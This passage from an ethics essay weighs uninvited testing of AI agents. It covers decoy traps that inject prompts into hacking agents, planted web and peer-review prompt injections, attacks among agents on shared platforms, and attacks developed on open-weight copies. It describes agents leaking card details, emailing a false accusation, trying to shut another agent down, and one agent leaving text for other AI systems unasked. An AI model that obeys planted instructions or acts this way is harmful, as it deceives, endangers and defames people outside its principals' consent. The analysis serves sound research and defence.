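Hardly anyone who defends uninvited testing thinks that testers may do as they like. Klyman and colleagues would protect only research that follows strict good-faith rules. Four conditions come up repeatedly: the tester should intrude as little as possible, keep away from other people's data, report promptly and not demand money. The US Justice Department's prosecution policy also rules out demands for money. The three tests described above meet the conditions to different degrees:

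| Condition | Liu and colleagues, 36 services | Minnesota, Linux | CodeWall, McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least intrusion | Mostly, though the imitation of Writesonic went further than necessary | No, since a simulated project would have worked | Doubtful, since the agent continued after it had proved the flaw |
| No use of other people's data | Apparently met | Met, but the test used other people's time | Not met |
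| Prompt report | Met | The researchers told the community before submitting the paper | Met, the next day |
| No demand for money | Met | Met | Met, though the article doubled as an advertisement |

A company may reasonably want credit for its work, and commercial interest isn't extortion. But it gives the company a reason to violate the condition of least intrusion, because a headline about 46.5 million messages attracts more customers than one about a single employee's identifier. An academic who needs a publishable result has a similar but weaker incentive.

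The tester also decides whether the conditions are met. CodeWall believed it had kept to the minimum, and Wu and Lu believed their study was safe. The law could instead judge testers by the results of their tests. In August 2026 Latvia opened a consultation on a legal safe harbour that, as Disclose.io's security research blog *Running With Scissors* (2026) puts it, "protects outcomes, not intent". Such a rule gives testers a strong reason to choose tests that can't go badly wrong, though it is hard on careful testers who are unlucky.

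Another way is to have an independent reviewer check the plan first. IEEE S&P responded to the Linux affair by setting up an ethics committee that can reject a paper even if a university board has approved the research. This discourages bad studies, but the committee reviews papers only after the experiment is over. A reviewer who saw the full plan beforehand could have suggested the simulated project.

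### Whether they are enough without consent

When a researcher tests from their own account, the four conditions are almost enough. The rival has opened its agent to the public and must expect some odd messages. If someone tries for a refund of £40.01, returns the penny and reports the flaw that day, the rival has lost a few minutes and learned something valuable. It can still complain that a stranger lied to its agent, and in Britain the researcher might have committed an offence. But testing without consent seems a fairly minor wrong here, because the harm is so small and the possible benefit to other customers is much larger.

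Requiring consent in every such case would also deter good-faith research. Disclose.io describes a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas on how broad anti-hacking laws discourage good-faith researchers. Fraudsters aren't discouraged in the same way, so a rule against probing agents without permission mainly stops the people who would have reported what they found.

The conditions fail completely when a test makes the agent act on other people. With one short email, a tester could get the rival's agent to tell the courier that a parcel is lost. If the tester read nobody's data, reported the result within the hour and asked for nothing, the test would meet all four conditions, yet a driver might still face questions about a theft that never happened. The conditions protect owners and the people in their databases, but not people like the driver and the Linux maintainers. Only their consent,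 or that of someone responsible for them, would protect them.

Tests that reach other people's data break the conditions, so anyone who accepts the conditions can't defend CodeWall's reading of search histories. A researcher who already has good evidence of a leak can report it to the owner or the data protection regulator without reading any more of the data.

The researcher should also ask the owner first, unless asking would ruin the test, which it rarely does with an agent. Someone with nothing to gain from the result should review the plan. If the owner refuses, a test run from the researcher's own account wouldn't always be wrong, but the researcher should at least explain why the public's interest outweighs the refusal. If the owner doesn't reply, going ahead is easier to justify, but the researcher still doesn't have consent.

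The researcher who suspects that the rival's agent leaks addresses can test it with a consenting friend's address instead of a stranger's. The researcher and the friend each buy a kettle, and the researcher then asks the agent, from their own account, for the address on the friend's order. If the agent sends it, the researcher has proved the leak using only the data of people who consented. If it sends a third customer's address by mistake, the researcher has to stop, delete it and tell the rival, but someone who never agreed to the test has still had their address sent to a stranger.

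## Borderline cases: visiting agents, planted text and local copies

In most of the cases so far, somebody picked a target and attacked it. But hostile text can also sit on a web page until someone's agent reads it, and an attack developed on one laptop may work on agents in hundreds of shops. Judging these cases depends less on who owns the agent than on who gave permission, what limits the test had and who bore the harm.

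### Traps for visiting agents

Suppose a stranger's hacking agent starts probing the retailer's web server. The retailer controls the server, so it needs nobody's permission to leave false information there for intruders. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a program that does this automatically. Mantis runs decoys, such as a login page with a deliberate flaw, alongside the real services. When an agent exploits the flaw, Mantis puts a prompt injection in the reply, with formatting codes that hide it from human readers. The injection contains congratulations on having almost broken in, along with instructions for what to do next.

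The defender chooses that next step. In a "tarpit", the defender sends the agent into a fake file system with an endless supply of folders. Each folder can list thousands more, and the agent's operator pays for the model to read the useless names. In a "counterstrike", the agent runs a command that gives the defender control of the computer the agent is running on.

In tests with 2024 models on three easy practice targets, Mantis achieved its assigned aim about 95% of the time. With Mantis running, less than 3% of the agents' break-in attempts succeeded, compared with at least 60% in every set-up without it.

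The tarpit raises the operator's bill, but it runs entirely on the defender's server, and the operator can end the expense by calling off the attack. The counterstrike takes control of a computer that the retailer has no authority over. Being attacked doesn't give the retailer that authority, just as a householder who may lock a burglar out may not search the burglar's flat.

The computer an attack comes from may not belong to the attacker. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly from a Modal customer's exposed application, so a counterstrike could have hit that customer. A counterstrike could also hit an authorised tester. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) describes a decoy that got a security-testing agent to download a program, inspect it and then run it, without any explicit prompt injection. Three of the testing tools in the study had no sandbox, so an attack like this could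 take over the tester's own computer.

Pasquini now favours gentler traps that try to identify the attacking agent. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) regard running code on an attacker's machine as a form of hacking back that isn't generally applicable. Their decoy services require something from the visitor, such as a written record of the change it wants to make, before handing over fake credentials. Using the wording of the agent's response and any model name it gives, their method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. A retailer that knows which model attacked it may also know which provider could close the attacker's account.

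Other recent defences don't give the visitor any instructions. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used decoys to recognise attackers and then sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the website. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real site in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and in 5 with it. The hacking tool ARTEX broke in 20 of 40 times without the defence and never with it, though only 31 of the runs with the defence were valid. *Optional Traps* (2026) relies on fake assets and a decoy password, which work whether or not a model obeys hidden text.

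All these defences are easier to justify once the visitor has shown bad intent, so Mantis waits for an exploit. But one of its decoys is a file server that treats an anonymous login as an exploit. Public archives have long offered anonymous logins so that anyone can download files. A harmless program could therefore set off the trap.

Many websites plant instructions for AI agents without first checking for bad intent, so a shopper's assistant comparing kettle prices would read the same text as a program copying the whole site. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 web pages. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyright, and about 3,100 to detect AI visitors. But more than half were meant to disrupt the visitor, usually by making it produce nonsense, and 157 contained commands, such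 as one to delete every file on the computer. In tests of 13 models, the one that followed such instructions most often did so only about 8% of the time.

The retailer may therefore stop, delay or identify a visiting agent on its own server, ideally after the agent has done something no honest visitor would do. Taking over the operator's computer is an intrusion, even if the operator attacked first. Text that every visitor reads is harder to judge because it depends on the instructions in the text. A request not to copy customers' reviews harms nobody, but a command to delete files is an attack on strangers, even if few agents obey it.

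### Hostile text in public places

The retailer might also use an agent to browse the web and want to know how it handles hostile pages. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, tested commercial browsing agents on the live internet. They made up a German refrigerator, built a website for it with a credit card form, got the site into Google's search results and wrote Reddit posts that directed agents there. The agent gave away private details such as a card number and address in all ten trials that started from a Reddit post but in none of the ten that started at the website, apparently because it trusted Reddit more.

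The researchers were free to risk the data they had given their own agent, but anybody's agent could read the posts. They reduced the danger by choosing a product that nobody would look for, avoiding busy pages and not saving anything an agent typed into the form.

An obscure name doesn't always keep a test contained, though. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online to find out whether AI systems would recognise that it wasn't real. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT could then suggest bixonimania to someone who described only sore, itchy eyes. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) reports that Gemini and Microsoft Copilot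 also spread the false information. The experiment revealed a weakness, but the people who got false medical advice hadn't agreed to take part.

Hidden instructions in research papers can also reach AI systems they were not written for. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts in a public archive that contained hidden text for AI reviewers, such as an instruction to write only a positive review. Anyone who asked a chatbot to summarise one of these manuscripts would have passed the hidden text to the chatbot too.

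It is unclear how much the planted text affected the reviews. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the prompts and found that the model's review was very positive even without it. But *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings.

A prompt planted in a paper doesn't need to ask for praise to test whether reviewers use AI against the rules, though authors who asked for it could say they were only testing. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025), one author who had planted a self-serving prompt admits they hadn't considered a neutral one at the time.

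The organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, hid a neutral instruction in each submitted paper. It said to include in the review two phrases, which they had picked at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models. Staff checked each one by hand, and the conference rejected 497 papers linked to the reviewers responsible.

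In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, one researcher called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" and said that people blame reviewers too much. The rejections may also have hurt co-authors who had broken no rule. But the organisers had authority over the reviewing process, sent the papers to people they had chosen, and punished only breaches of a rule the reviewers had accepted. Two odd phrases also damage a review much less than an order to hide a paper's faults.

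Someone who puts hostile text on a public page has much less control over who reads it. The retailer may attack its own browsing agent, but that doesn't entitle it to attack every other agent that finds the page. The same is true when an agent plants text without being told to, as one did during AISI's test when it left text for other AI systems.

The simplest solution is to test on a private page. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes tests in which the researchers posted hostile comments on their own website. If the retailer closes such a site to outsiders, it can make the comments as hostile as it likes.

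A test on a real platform such as Reddit needs the platform's permission, and the planted text should have only a trivial effect on a stranger's agent, such as making it write a code word. A request for card numbers on a public page fails this standard. Li and colleagues kept the risk to strangers low, but the strangers hadn't agreed to it. Deleting the page afterwards may not be enough. Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where other people's software can still read them.

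### Shared platforms

When agents with different owners use the same platform, each reads what the others write, so a test of one can easily involve the rest. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) put six agents on two private servers on Discord, a chat service. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, and many tried to break them. Each agent ran on its own isolated machine but could also use email.

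One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its server and keep a link to the document in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added invented holidays with special rules. On one of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the constitution with a third agent without being asked. The people running these agents were part of the study, so the attack mostly affected people who had agreed to it.

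In a later attack, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it that a named man was trying to hurt people. Ash emailed the false warning to its whole mailing list and beyond. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, and failed only because of a temporary suspension unrelated to the experiment. If the name had belonged to a real person, the test could have ruined his reputation. Running the agents on isolated machines didn't contain the warning because their email and social media were still connected to the outside world.

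An owner who wants to expose an agent to hostile peers may not need to supply them. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) analysed 228,684 Moltbook posts from early 2026 and classed 18.28% as harmful. That figure probably overstates the danger, because most of those posts were only manipulative and the classifier may have applied that label too readily. But 1.48% of all posts were explicitly malicious, including attempts to steal passwords or get agents to run dangerous commands. An agent that reads 200 random posts has about a 95% chance of meeting at least one of these (1 − 0.9852²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

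Letting an agent read such posts puts no new burden on other owners if the agent can't post, send email or run commands outside a sandbox. Without these limits, it might pass on an attack, as Ash did with the constitution.

Adding a hostile peer is different because it can affect other owners' agents. Suppose the courier runs a channel where several shops' refund agents check on parcels, and the retailer posts a false delivery report there to test whether its own agent relies on it. The courier can permit the post, but another shop's agent may read it and refuse a refund to an honest customer. The courier could solve this by requiring every shop that joins the channel to agree first to announced tests that use invented parcel numbers.

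Moltbook has no obvious equivalent. Its users can expect hostile posts, but that doesn't mean they have consented to an attack, even by someone who plans to undo the harm.

If a post could make another agent leak data or shut down, the tester needs consent from everyone whose agent might read it, which is practically impossible to get on a public platform. It is unclear whether a post that would waste a few seconds of other agents' time is acceptable. People already post nonsense on such platforms, and each owner loses very little, but thousands of testers doing this could make the platform useless.

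A simulation avoids the problem. *Got a Secret?* (2026) simulated a community in which agents pressured by hostile peers revealed private information despite explicit instructions to redact it. The retailer could test its own agent for the same failure without involving anyone else's.

### Attacks developed on a local copy

Suppose the rival's refund agent runs on an open-weight model. The retailer's tester downloads the same model, connects it to a simulated shop and finds an email that reliably gets a false refund. The tester must keep to the model's licence but needs nobody's consent for this, even though the rival uses the same model, because the copy has no real customers and doesn't affect the rival's computers.

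If the tester then sends the email to the rival's live agent without asking, to confirm that it works there too, that is an uninvited test like any other. Success on the local copy doesn't excuse it. The tester could instead give the email to the rival, which can try it on a staging copy and report the result.

The local result is good reason to warn the rival but doesn't prove that its agent is vulnerable, since the agent's instructions and payment software may differ. It is even weaker evidence about shops that use other models. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that worked on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 also worked on other models 39.1% of the time on average, compared with 82.5% for attacks found on GPT-5. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5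 but 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attacks tuned with access to open models' internals didn't transfer to frontier models. An attack developed on a downloaded model therefore mainly threatens shops that use that model or another weak one.

Publishing the email could affect all those shops at once, so it can do far more harm than one uninvited test. It isn't an intrusion, though, since the tester hasn't touched anyone's system. If 1,000 shops use the model and the email works on a quarter of them, a fraudster who takes one £400 refund from each vulnerable shop gets £100,000. One successful uninvited test on the rival's agent would have put £400 at risk.

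Keeping the attack secret is risky too, because a fraudster can download the model and find the same attack. With a closed model, the tester can tell the provider, which can change the model for all its customers. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but it can't replace the copies that shops already run. The tester is also unlikely to know who all those shops are.

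The tester should first tell the model's developer, the rival and any large hosting companies that offer the model. Soon afterwards, the tester could publish a general description of the flaw and a remedy that doesn't depend on the model, such as payment software that rejects any refund above the order price. Shops could then protect themselves without seeing the exact email, which is the part most useful to a fraudster.

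Other researchers need the exact wording to check the finding, and the tester could share it with them privately. Publishing it after a fixed delay, such as 90 days, is harder to judge. Some shops would still be vulnerable, and neither the model's developer nor the rival could accept that risk on their behalf. But if the tester waited until every shop had fixed the flaw, the wording might never be published.
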